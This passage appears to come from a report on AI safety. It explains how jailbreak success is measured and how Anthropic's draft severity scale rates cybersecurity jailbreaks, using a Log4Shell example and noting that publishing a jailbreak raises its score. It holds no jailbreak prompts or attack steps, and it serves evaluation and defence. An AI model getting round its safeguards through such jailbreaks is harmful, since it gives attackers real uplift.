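The attacker's last step is to turn a successful jailbreak into harm. AISI warns that its measure of success doesn't show whether a model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that accounts for some of this. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total sets a level from 0 to 4, each several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it.

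The scale ranks jailbreaks but doesn't estimate the probability of harm, and a jailbreak's level can change while the model stays the same. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its level. One that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for ease of discovery while it stays secret, and gets the highest score as soon as someone posts it online.
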